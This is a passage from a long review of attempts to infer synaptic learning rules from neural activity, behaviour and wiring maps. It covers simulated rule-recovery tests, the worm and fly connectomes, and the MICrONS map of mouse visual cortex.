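| x·s − 0.05w | 0.87 | 0.91 | 57% |
| x·s² − 0.05y | 0.97 | 0.97 | 35% |
| x·y·w·s − 0.05s | 0.27 | 0.34 | 80% |

The model that predicted choices best had the least accurate weights. Longer experiments did not reliably make the weights more accurate. When the team used the Taylor series to fit the first rule, extending the session from 240 to 1,920 trials raised the improvement in predicting choices from 62 to 80 per cent but lowered the match to the weights from 0.78 to 0.64. A model can therefore predict an animal's behaviour well even when it describes the animal's synapses incorrectly.

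These tests made the task easier in some respects. The simulated network had the same architecture as the one that produced the data, every plastic synapse followed the same rule, and the team knew all the inputs. They did not need to know the individual starting weights and drew new ones at random. A connectome could supply the right architecture, although Mehta and colleagues warn that any mismatch could lead to the wrong rule. They later applied the method to the choices of real fruit flies.

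### Different rules with indistinguishable activity

Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar test in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*. They simulated a neuron with three inputs that learned by Oja's rule, and recorded its output for 200 time steps from many starting points. They then trained two artificial networks against each other. The first produced a candidate learning rule for another simulated neuron, and the second was trained to distinguish that neuron's activity from the original recordings. Training continued until the second network could no longer distinguish them.

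The fitted rules differed from Oja's. They produced statistically matching activity, but the weights never settled on the direction in which the inputs vary most. When the team let the candidate rule use more information, such as the average weight of all the synapses, they got a different rule that also fitted. The rules also worked in new conditions. For example, a rule fitted to a neuron with 39 inputs still reproduced the activity of the neuron with three. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should look for families of rules that fit the data, and should make predictions that all the rules in a family share.

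The journal eLife published critical reviews alongside *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*. Two of the three reviewers noted that the method tries to match only the neuron's outputs and ignores the inputs that produced them. This matters for the two-input neuron described earlier, whose output variance is about 3 with weights of either (0.71, 0.71) or (1.22, 0), since 1.22² × 2 is about 3. If the inputs follow a bell curve, the outputs have the same distribution in both cases, so output data alone can't distinguish the two sets of weights. Someone who also knows the inputs can distinguish them with a single example, such as x = (0, 1), where the output is 0.71 with the first set of weights and 0 with the second.

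One reviewer added that Oja's rule is a polynomial, and two different polynomials cannot agree everywhere, so sufficiently varied data could in principle identify it. Mehta and colleagues similarly suspect that unlimited data would leave only one formula. Different formulas sometimes fitted their data equally well, which they attribute to limited data. For example, if an input x is always 0 or 1, x and x² are equal, and no recording can show which belongs in the rule. They therefore gave the odours in their simulations a strength of 0.75.

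The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Ramesh and colleagues showed that output activity alone can be too little to identify a learning rule, even one of the simplest known. They did not show that the rules are impossible to tell apart in principle. Their result still matters in practice because experimenters record few of a cortical neuron's inputs.

### Searches through thousands of rules

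Newer studies look for plausible rules in networks of spiking neurons, which resemble brains more closely. In *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025), each of the four types of connection between excitatory and inhibitory neurons has its own rule with six adjustable numbers, making 24 in total. The only data to match are the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons once activity has settled. Two averages cannot determine 24 unknowns, so many rules are bound to fit. The main advance is a faster search. Simulating two minutes of activity takes about five minutes on one processor, so the method first narrows the search with equations that give approximate firing rates almost instantly.

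Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) searched for learning rules that produce activity like that of the cortex. They found thousands of combinations of such rules that could also support learning and memory in large simulated networks. Because so many combinations work, realistic behavior in a network with one hand-built rule is only weak evidence that brains use that rule.

*Systematic analysis of meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules reveals degeneracy and fragility* (Huehne and colleagues, 2025) compared the wiring produced by many spike-timing rules that keep a network stable. Some very different rules led to very similar wiring, as in the case of Oja's rule and random search, but some nearly identical rules led to drastically different wiring. This second result is a separate problem for the Bayesian approach, because a researcher might reject the true rule after testing a slightly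 wrong version of it.

### Designing an experiment to separate two rules

One of the eLife reviewers suggested addressing this ambiguity with experiments in which the candidate rules make different predictions. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) had already simulated such an experiment in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. In a brain–machine interface, electrodes record neurons in an animal's brain and a computer translates their activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter writes the translation, called the decoder, and therefore knows exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor. The experimenter can also change the decoder suddenly, so that the animal has to learn again.

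Portes and colleagues compared an error-driven rule with a reward-modulated one. The error-driven rule needs an internal estimate, M, of how each neuron affects the cursor. After a sudden change of decoder, this estimate is bound to be partly wrong. The reward-modulated rule needs no estimate. It relies on random fluctuations in each neuron's activity and reinforces those that come before a better result than expected. Averaged over many trials, the changes follow the real decoder, D:

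Error-driven: ΔW ∝ M · ε · hᵀ

Reward-modulated: ΔW ∝ Dᵀ · ε · hᵀ

ΔW is the predicted change in the connections among the neurons, ε is the cursor's error, h is the neurons' activity, and the superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. Suppose a neuron used to move the cursor up and now moves it right, and the cursor keeps stopping too far to the left. A rule that uses only the old decoder does not change this neuron's inputs, while the reward-modulated rule strengthens them.

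Since nobody can measure all the connections, the team looked at how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, before and after learning, and checked which of the two predictions the change resembled more. In simulated networks, this method identified the right rule over a wide range of conditions, even when the team had to estimate M from the activity recorded before the decoder changed.

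The method failed in three situations. When the internal estimate improved until it matched the new decoder, both rules predicted the same change. When strong feedback about the cursor's position dominated the activity, networks that learned from reward looked error-driven. When the random fluctuations were confined to a few patterns shared across neurons, the team could not reliably identify the error-driven networks. Portes and colleagues also expect that a real experiment might need to record many neurons for a long time. However, the method needs no labelled examples or wiring map, and a laboratory that already trains monkeys to use such interfaces could try it.

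### Recovering the wiring is a different problem

Some impressive recent work recovers connections from activity, which is easy to confuse with recovering a learning rule. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions underlying the activity of simulated neural assemblies*, Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the activity of simulated neurons from one moment to the next. In a network of 8,000 neurons, they recovered all 64 million connection weights almost perfectly, despite some noise. In smaller networks, they also recovered the types of neuron and an external input that they had hidden from the model.

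But the weights in these simulations never changed, so there was no learning rule to find. The team also observed every neuron and needed about 20,000 time points for the best results with 1,000 neurons. If the method worked on recordings short enough for the weights to stay nearly constant, researchers could apply it before and after learning and subtract the two sets of weights to get Δw. Allier and colleagues list changing connections among the features they have yet to add.

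The accuracy of inferred connections also depends on the network's activity. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated cultures of 512 neurons and inferred their connections by measuring how much one neuron's past activity helps predict another's. The inference generally worked best when activity was neither highly synchronized nor dominated by noise. When all neurons fire at once, direct influences are hard to separate from indirect ones. An apparent change in wiring during learning could therefore result from a change in activity alone.

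A model can also rely on connections that do not exist. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes an automated search for models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. One model made little use of this input and used false connections within the first group as a kind of memory. Another had the right connections, with the correct signs and relative strengths. As with learning rules, an intervention also exposed the error. When the researchers pushed the circuits into an extreme state and watched them recover, the model with false connections oscillated in a way that the original simulated circuit did not.

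### Which data identify a rule best

No group has scored every kind of data on the same networks, so a ranking has to combine results from different tests. From most to least useful, it is roughly this:

1. **Activity throughout learning, with known inputs.** This recovered Oja's rule term by term and tolerated missing neurons. It is more powerful still when the experimenter controls the inputs or the decoder.
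2. **Synaptic weights measured repeatedly.** These might rank first if the measurements were clean, but they lose their value quickly as noise increases.
3. **Behaviour.** Choices and rewards can reveal a simple rule in a small circuit with a known architecture, but a good prediction of behaviour is a poor guide to whether the rule is right.
4. **Output activity without the inputs, or long-run averages.** Many different rules fit such data.
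5. **A single map of the final wiring.** None of these tests recovered a learning rule from one. A map is more useful for supplying the architecture that the other methods need.

The tests leave out many of the difficulties of studying real brains. Nayebi and colleagues considered four learning rules and Portes and colleagues considered two, and both sets included the true rule. Most of the simulated networks used one rule throughout, whereas an animal learning a movement may change its cortex, cerebellum and other structures at once, perhaps by different rules. Attention can also alter brain activity without changing the synapses. Nayebi and colleagues gave each unit independent noise, but fluctuations in a brain often affect many neurons together, and averaging over more cells does not remove these shared fluctuations.

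The methods also assume that a synapse's next change depends only on current or recent signals and its present weight. But a real synapse's earlier activity also affects how readily it changes later, a property called metaplasticity. Two synapses with the same weight and current activity could therefore change by different amounts, and no choice of the 27 coefficients could describe both.

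## Complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly

Learning rules depend on neural activity, which a wiring map does not contain. To test a rule on a mapped nervous system, researchers must either record the neurons' activity or predict it from the map. They have been trying to predict it longest for the worm *C. elegans*, and started more recently with the fruit fly.

### Forty years with the worm's map

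The first map of the worm's 302 neurons came out in 1986. Its makers spent about ten years on it, tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, according to Kyllmann and Keesey's review *Connectomes* (2026). Many researchers hailed the map as a blueprint for how signals flow through the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Mapping has since become much faster. By 2021, researchers had completed eight more worm maps in two years, according to Jain and Lichtman.

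Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are still incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are unknown. This is partly because some neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, and the map does not show how quickly these transmitters act.

In 2021, researchers introduced a set of coloured markers that identifies each neuron in a living worm, which let them compare recordings of the whole brain with the map. They found no correlation, and a second team replicated this the following year. But these comparisons had a weakness. They relied on neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together because a third one drives both.

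### Measuring how signals spread

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, avoided this problem by activating neurons one at a time. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried the coloured markers, a calcium sensor and a light-sensitive protein to switch it on. They immobilised each worm under a microscope and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes while filming the activity of the others.

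The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. They call these pairs functionally connected. The signal may have travelled through other neurons, so a functional connection does not imply a direct synapse.

The wiring roughly predicted the results. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. Yet in many directly wired pairs, the team was confident that the second neuron did not respond.

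Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to find out what responses the wiring predicts. They weighted each connection by its number of synapses, took its sign from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. The neuron pairs with the largest predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in real worms. Across all pairs, though, the predictions had an R² below zero, which means that even after the best possible rescaling they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

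The team then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. Agreement improved but remained poor. The team acknowledges that the model's simplified neurons could account for some of the remaining error, but the model cannot explain why some neurons responded strongly when almost no wiring led to them.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

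Neurons can also release chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules. To test their role, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release them normally. These worms had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their activity matched the wiring somewhat better.

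The clearest example is a neuron called RID, whose outgoing synapses are few and weak. When the team activated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the wiring model predicted no response. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. The team searched the rest of the data and found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through peptides. The total number of pairs that use peptides is probably higher, since many may use synapses as well. Some of the peptide signals arrived in less than a second, about as fast as signals through the other functional connections.

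This matters for learning rules in two ways. First, it can reverse a rule's prediction. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through a synapse, but peptides make its actual effect excitatory. Suppose a modeller tests the Hebbian rule Δw = η · x · y, where x and y are the activities of AFD and AIY, measured as deviations from their averages, and η is 0.1. If AFD's activity is 1 and the modeller expects −0.5 in AIY based on the map, the rule predicts a change of −0.05. If AIY's real activity is +0.5, the same rule predicts +0.05. The modeller could reject the correct rule because the activity inferred from the map was wrong.

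Second, peptide signaling means that the lack of a wired route for a teaching signal is weaker evidence against a learning rule. The neuron RID reaches its targets almost without wires, and only cells with the right receptors respond, so this kind of signal can differ between neurons. Before rejecting a rule, a researcher would also have to check which neurons release which peptides and which have the receptors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these connections in the worm and describes a dense network.

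The worm may be an extreme case. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits a very small animal, and that in mammals, peptides might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of the brain. The genes added to their worms also made them crawl at less than a fifth of the normal speed, so signals may spread differently in healthy animals.

### What the wiring still constrains

The broad organisation of the worm's wiring map, like its individual connections, seems to be a poor guide to the flow of signals. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to sort 188 head neurons into groups, first by their wiring and then by their signals, measured in the same recordings. The wiring produced 20 groups and the signals produced six. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means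 no more overlap than chance, the two scored 0.105. The match did not improve when the algorithm was forced to make the same number of groups each time.

The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Its neurons formed a separate group in both analyses, probably because only two synaptic connections link them to the rest of the nervous system. The two networks also had different cores of highly connected neurons, with only one pair, AVEL and AVER, in both. A researcher looking for the source of a broadcast teaching signal therefore can't assume that the neurons with the most synapses have the widest influence.

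A second study from the same laboratory was more encouraging. The Transmitter reports that Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the recorded activity and used it to predict the rest. Training could adjust the model's connections only where the worm has them. The model predicted responses well, even between neurons not joined by a synapse, because it used indirect routes. It did poorly when the team scrambled the map or removed the restriction.

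This result is compatible with the failure of the earlier simulation. Synapse counts alone did not predict activity, but a map combined with recordings predicted it much better than recordings alone. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, concludes that most signalling follows the wiring. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, objected that researchers cannot tell which routes the model relies on. He suggested testing the model on a well-understood part of the worm's nervous system, such as the sensory circuits.

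Some of the mismatch may also come from mixing fast and slow influences. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that estimates how each neuron influences the others after different delays. The method was not given the independent wiring maps, but the connections it inferred from recordings of 21 worms matched them better than those inferred by existing methods. But the recordings captured only four images per second, so they could not separate influences whose delays differ by a few tens of milliseconds.

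### Complete maps of the fruit fly

The fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fly's brain with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Scientists and trained proofreaders had been correcting the map since 2019. Software predicted the main neurotransmitter of most neurons, which helps modellers decide whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

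That map covered only the brain. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in June 2026, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their collaborators published a map of a male's complete central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*.

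*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the male fly map. Seven ion-beam microscopes imaged the tissue for 13 months at a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction. The whole nervous system occupied only 0.082 cubic millimetres. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The map contains 166,691 neurons, which the team sorted into 11,691 types.

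The software found 312 million synapses, counted as sites where a neuron receives a signal. Only 40.1 per cent of these connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, which leaves about 125 million, the figure Google gives. Roughly 18 per cent of the synapses the software found were false, and it missed about 19 per cent of the real ones.

These gaps matter less for strong connections than for weak ones. If the map captured each synapse with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others, it would miss a single-synapse connection 60 per cent of the time, but a ten-synapse connection only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). Such a map is therefore good for finding which neurons are strongly connected, but much less suited to testing a learning rule that works by adding and removing single synapses.

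Researchers have used the fly maps to make predictions that experiments later confirmed. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one involving two kinds of visual neuron, LC10a and LC10c, which carry information about fly-sized objects. In the map, one group of inhibitory neurons receives signals from LC10a and targets LC10c, while another does the reverse. This suggested a switch in which each pathway can suppress the other. Because the switch also connects to neurons involved in aggression, researchers predicted that the fly's internal state would affect it. Later experiments showed that aggressive behaviour triggered with light depends on the switch.

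### A spiking model of the whole fly brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate an entire fly brain, which is harder than predicting one circuit by inspecting its wiring. They built a model of more than 125,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each neuron follows a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage rises or falls with each input and drifts back towards a resting level between inputs. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets.

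The strength of the connection from one neuron to another was

weight = sign × number of synapses × c

The team took the number of synapses from the map and used the predicted neurotransmitter to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The strength of a single synapse, the constant c, was the same throughout the brain and was the only number they tuned. They gave all the neurons the same electrical properties.

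Shiu and colleagues then activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons and observed which other neurons fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding area would drive the motor neurons, and the team confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. In a separate test, the model identified the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

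Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, write that models of this kind reproduce known circuit dynamics in the fly, but that most models still leave out neuromodulation. The tests also covered fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles, and mainly concerned which neurons would become active. That is an easier test than predicting the size of the response in every pair of neurons, which the worm model failed to do. The difference between the two results therefore does not show that flies are more predictable than worms.

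### A visual network trained on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled a smaller part of the brain but fitted more of its properties. Their network covers 64 types of neuron in the pathways that detect motion. These pathways consist of nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye, so the team combined several partial maps into a standard column and repeated it 721 times. The full network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

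The formula for the weights resembles the one in the whole-brain model, but each pair of connected cell types A and B has its own constant:

weight = sign × number of synapses × c(A, B)

Ten synapses between two cell types are therefore always twice as strong as five, but the strength of a single synapse can differ from one pair of types to another. Each cell type also has its own resting voltage and its own time constant, which sets how quickly it responds. In total, the team had to fit 734 numbers, compared with well over a million without the map.

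The team set these numbers by using backpropagation to train the network to estimate motion in video clips, rather than by fitting them to recordings. A small additional network translated the neurons' activity into the motion estimate. This second network received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own. Here too, backpropagation was only the researchers' tool for finding plausible properties for the neurons.

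Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond mainly when light increases, and others mainly when it decreases. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons respond to motion in particular directions and that the neurons that send them signals do not.

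Further tests separated the effects of the wiring and the training. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted the light preferences accurately, but not the direction of motion to which neurons respond. The perfect score on light preferences is therefore mostly evidence about the wiring and the signs. With training but only a coarse map of which cell types connect, the network predicted activity poorly. Direction of motion was harder to predict, and required both the detailed map and training on the task.

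This approach works best when researchers know what a circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, but the purpose of many circuits elsewhere in the brain is unclear. The 50 trained versions of the model also ended up with different values for the fitted numbers. When their predictions agree, researchers can be more confident in them, but agreement doesn't mean the model has found the true properties of each synapse.

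### How much recording a map needs

Direct measurements show the limits of predicting neural activity from wiring, even in the fly's visual system. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) compared the measured responses of many visual cell types with the responses their wiring would suggest. A neuron's few strongest inputs have an outsized influence on its activity, so they are more useful for predicting it than its many weak ones. This helps explain why the whole-brain model could follow strong pathways from taste to feeding while treating every synapse alike.

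Recordings can supply much of the information that a wiring map lacks. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how much recording is necessary, using pairs of simulated networks. One network represented the brain. The other had the same wiring, but its neurons had different electrical properties, which the researchers adjusted to make it match the first. When they trained the second network only to perform the same task, its internal activity often remained different. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove this ambiguity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) also highlights this result. The theory can also indicate which neurons are most worth recording.

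A chain of three neurons illustrates why the choice matters. Suppose A excites B through ten synapses, and B excites C through five. Each neuron's activity is the activity of the one before it, times the number of synapses, times the strength of a single synapse. If A's activity is 1 and the strengths are 0.1 and 0.2, B's activity is 1 and C's is also 1. If the strengths are 0.2 and 0.1, B's activity is 2 but C's is still 1. A and C are equally active in both cases, so recording them cannot distinguish the cases, but recording B can. The difference would also affect a Hebbian learning rule, because the product x · y for the connection from B to C is twice as large in the second case.

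This result is encouraging for the study of learning because nobody can yet record every neuron in a fly's brain at the speed of single spikes. But the recordings establish only the activity of a network whose connections stay the same.

### Models that do not learn

Most of these models have fixed weights. The whole-brain fly model responds to sugar the same way no matter how often the stimulus is repeated, and the visual network doesn't change after training. Apart from work on specialised circuits, such as the one flies use to learn about odours, connectome-based models mostly predict what a nervous system does at one point in its life.

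They could still serve as a starting point. A researcher could add a candidate learning rule to a model, simulate an animal's training and compare the result with recordings made before and after. A complete map would supply the architecture needed for this comparison. However, an error in the predicted activity would affect every simulated weight change, and the changed weights would in turn alter the activity, so small errors could grow during training.

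Januszewski and Jain describe how a team led by Columbia University recently mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, in a circuit that resembles the cerebellum and predicts sensory signals. The team combined the map with other information to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

### What differs between individuals

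Researchers can also study learning by comparing static maps from several animals. Wiring that is the same in all of them probably comes from genes and development, while differences might reflect experience.

Researchers have so far found mostly similarities between individuals. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes the worm's neurons as identifiable across individuals and most of their connections as reproducible. In the fly, Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier maps of other flies. They found 7,205 cell types that were the same in male and female brains, 114 that differed in form between the sexes, 262 found only in the male, and 69 found only in the female. Two genes known to control sexual development are active in many of the neurons that differ, so experience is unlikely to explain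 most of these differences.

This supports the view that genes specify the general pattern of wiring, at least in small animals. It is weaker evidence about individual connections, because two neurons of the same type can differ in how many synapses they have with each partner. The worm maps show that individual connections do vary. For example, the shortest wired routes from RID to the three types of neuron it activates all rely on single-synapse connections that appear in only one of four worms.

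Such a difference could be learned, but it could also be an accident of development or a mistake in the map. Comparing the two halves of a single brain helps estimate how much difference accidents and mistakes produce. The halves share the same genes and much of the same experience, so differences between matching connections on the left and right come largely from chance and error. A difference between two animals is more interesting if it is clearly larger than these left-right differences. Even then, it may be due to the animals' genes, age or sex.

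A stronger test would compare groups of genetically similar animals that had learned different things. Kyllmann and Keesey note that only a handful of maps exist even for the worm, which limits what researchers can say about the effects of learning and experience. More maps would make the comparison possible, but synapse counts would still miss some effects of learning, because learning can make an existing synapse stronger or weaker without changing the number of synapses. In both fly models, connections between the same two types of neuron differ only in their number of synapses.

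## Cubic-millimetre maps of mouse and human cortex

The fly models had no recordings from the animal whose wiring they used, and they estimated a connection's strength largely by counting its synapses. A map of mouse visual cortex published in April 2025 improves on both. Researchers recorded the activity of many of the neurons before mapping them, and software measured the size of each synapse, which is a rough guide to its strength. The map comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a US government programme that aimed to improve AI by studying how the cortex computes.

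### Filming and mapping the same neurons

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the way all its neurons fire, as an example of something neuroscientists could not hope to get. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present what they call a first draft of such a dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

In March 2018, a team at Baylor College of Medicine used calcium imaging to record neurons in one male mouse on a treadmill as it watched videos. Each of the 14 sessions included about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips of films, sport and a virtual environment. Together the sessions covered an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex and three higher visual areas, though each session recorded only some of them.

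The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the same tissue into 27,972 sections. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it could ruin several sections in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the sections. At Princeton, software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells, including many that are not neurons, and found 524 million synapses. Manual checks suggested that 96 per cent of these synapses were real and that the software had found 89 per cent of the synapses in the tissue. Both figures are better than those for the map of the male fly.

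Most of the axons still contain errors. By September 2024, people and software had made just over a million corrections, but only 1,433 of the 84,035 separately reconstructed neurons had proofread axons, and many of those were incomplete. One axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. The software reconstructed dendrites much more accurately, and when it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it was right 99 per cent of the time. A researcher who corrects one axon can therefore identify many of its partners without correcting them too. Researchers traced connections from 94 proofread excitatory axons to 20,112 other neurons.

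### What became of the plan to improve AI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the first funder of MICrONS. In *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* (Chiu, 2018), the programme's manager, David Markowitz, explained the aim by noting that a person who has seen one Segway will recognise the next, whereas the algorithms of the time needed many examples. The teams included machine-learning specialists, who were to use the findings to make a program much better at recognising objects.

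The mapping succeeded, but the project has produced less for AI. John Ngai directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a large US research programme that later helped to fund the work. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he recalls that the project began by asking whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns, and writes that the answer is now "closer to 'yes'". He expects discoveries about cell types, inhibition and vision to inform AI models, but he does not name a learning algorithm or an improved object recogniser that came out of the project.

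So far, the clearest benefits have gone from AI to neuroscience. Artificial networks traced the neurons in the map, and Bae and colleagues note that tools built for MICrONS also helped complete the map of the adult fly brain. Some researchers are still trying to use the data to design AI systems. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the positions, connections and responses of MICrONS neurons to constrain recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. *BioNIC* (2026) uses the map to design an image classifier.

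### Neurons that respond alike connect more often

The main finding so far about how wiring relates to activity comes from *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether neurons that respond to the same things tend to connect. Results from the recordings alone were noisy, because only six clips, totalling one minute of video, were repeated within each session. The team therefore trained an artificial network, which they called a digital twin, to predict how each neuron would respond to any video.

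They ran the twin on 250 new clips and measured how closely the predicted responses of each pair of neurons rose and fell together. This signal correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. In other mice, the twin's estimates were closer to a benchmark based on 30 repeated clips than estimates from six real clips were. The main results also held with the real recordings instead of the twin.

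A neuron can only connect with cells that its axon reaches, so Ding and colleagues compared the partners of 148 proofread neurons with two groups of non-partners. The first was near misses, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the axon without forming a synapse. The second was neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close. On average, partners responded most like the sending neuron, near misses less so, and the more distant neurons least.

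This "like-to-like" rule therefore seems to work in two steps. Axons run mainly among neurons with similar responses, then connect preferentially with the most similar ones. The rule held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas, and for connections between them in both directions. Even so, most opportunities to connect did not produce a synapse, as an axon formed only about one for every millimetre of dendrite within its reach.

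The team also used the digital twin to separate what a neuron responds to (its features) from where in the visual field it responds (its location). Axons tended to run near the dendrites of neurons that matched in either respect. Among neurons close enough to connect, however, matching features made a synapse more likely, while matching locations generally did not. Ding and colleagues suggest that plasticity at individual synapses depends on features.

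Ding and colleagues found only a weak link between the size of the synapses joining two neurons and the similarity of the neurons' responses. Across 6,608 connected pairs, they report a correlation of 0.032, which means that similarity accounts for roughly 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. Their p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the result, implies a higher correlation of about 0.12, but even that would account for little more than 1 per cent.

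The true preference for similar partners may be stronger than the measured one. Among the 84 most thoroughly proofread neurons, proofreaders lost track of the typical axon at 43 per cent of its ends. Some real partners must therefore have been counted as non-partners, which makes the two groups look more alike.

Ding and colleagues also found that a neuron's partners were more similar to each other than predicted by a model in which the number of synapses between two neurons depended only on how similar those two were. This was true in three of the four types of connection studied. Partners can each resemble a neuron without resembling each other as much. For example, if a neuron responds to both vertical edges and rapid motion, some of its partners could share its preference for edges and others its preference for motion. They would then resemble the neuron more than they resembled each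 other.

### An artificial network with the same pattern

Ding and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Hebbian plasticity. Neurons that respond alike are often active together, so a Hebbian rule would strengthen the synapses between them. But the same paper shows that a very different rule can also produce the pattern.

The team trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits, using backpropagation. After training, units with similar responses were more likely to be strongly connected, and the effect was about as small as in the mouse. The partners of a single unit were also more similar to each other than the pairwise rule predicted. About a tenth of the connections were fairly strong and joined units with similar responses. Removing these reduced accuracy more than removing randomly chosen connections of the same strength.

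The removals suggest that like-to-like wiring helps a network do its job, and is not just a side effect of training. They reveal little about how the mouse acquired this wiring. A Hebbian rule and backpropagation would both probably produce it, so finding it gives little reason to favour either. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It uses backpropagation to train networks that can move synapses between the branches of a dendrite, and tests whether improving at a task "by any means" leads to brain-like arrangements. Whether a biologically plausible rule could learn the same arrangements is still unknown.

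In a classical Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, a Hebbian rule makes each weight proportional to how strongly two units vary together. Ding and colleagues note that their trained network worked with a weaker like-to-like effect than a Hopfield network has, similar to the one in the mouse. This is slight evidence against the simplest Hebbian model, but missing connections and noisy measurements would also weaken the effect in the mouse data.

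Similar neurons may also connect without learning, because chemical signals that guide growing axons could bring them together during development. A connection can also make two neurons' activity more similar. Suppose neuron B's activity is 0.1 times neuron A's, plus unrelated input that varies as much as A does. The correlation between A and B is then about 0.1, even if the synapse formed at random. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how similar the neurons were before they connected.

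### Synapses with a shared history

A single map contains one natural experiment on learning, because an axon sometimes forms two synapses with the same neuron. Both synapses receive the same presynaptic spikes and, apart from local differences within the dendrites, the same postsynaptic activity. If a learning rule depends only on these signals, the two synapses should end up similar in strength even if they started out different.

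Oja's rule shows why. If the two weights are wₐ and wᵦ, each changes by η(xy − y²w), with the same x and y. Subtracting one change from the other gives

Δ(wₐ − wᵦ) = −ηy²(wₐ − wᵦ)

The difference shrinks whenever the neuron is active. If ηy² is 0.01, about 5 per cent of the original difference remains after 300 steps.

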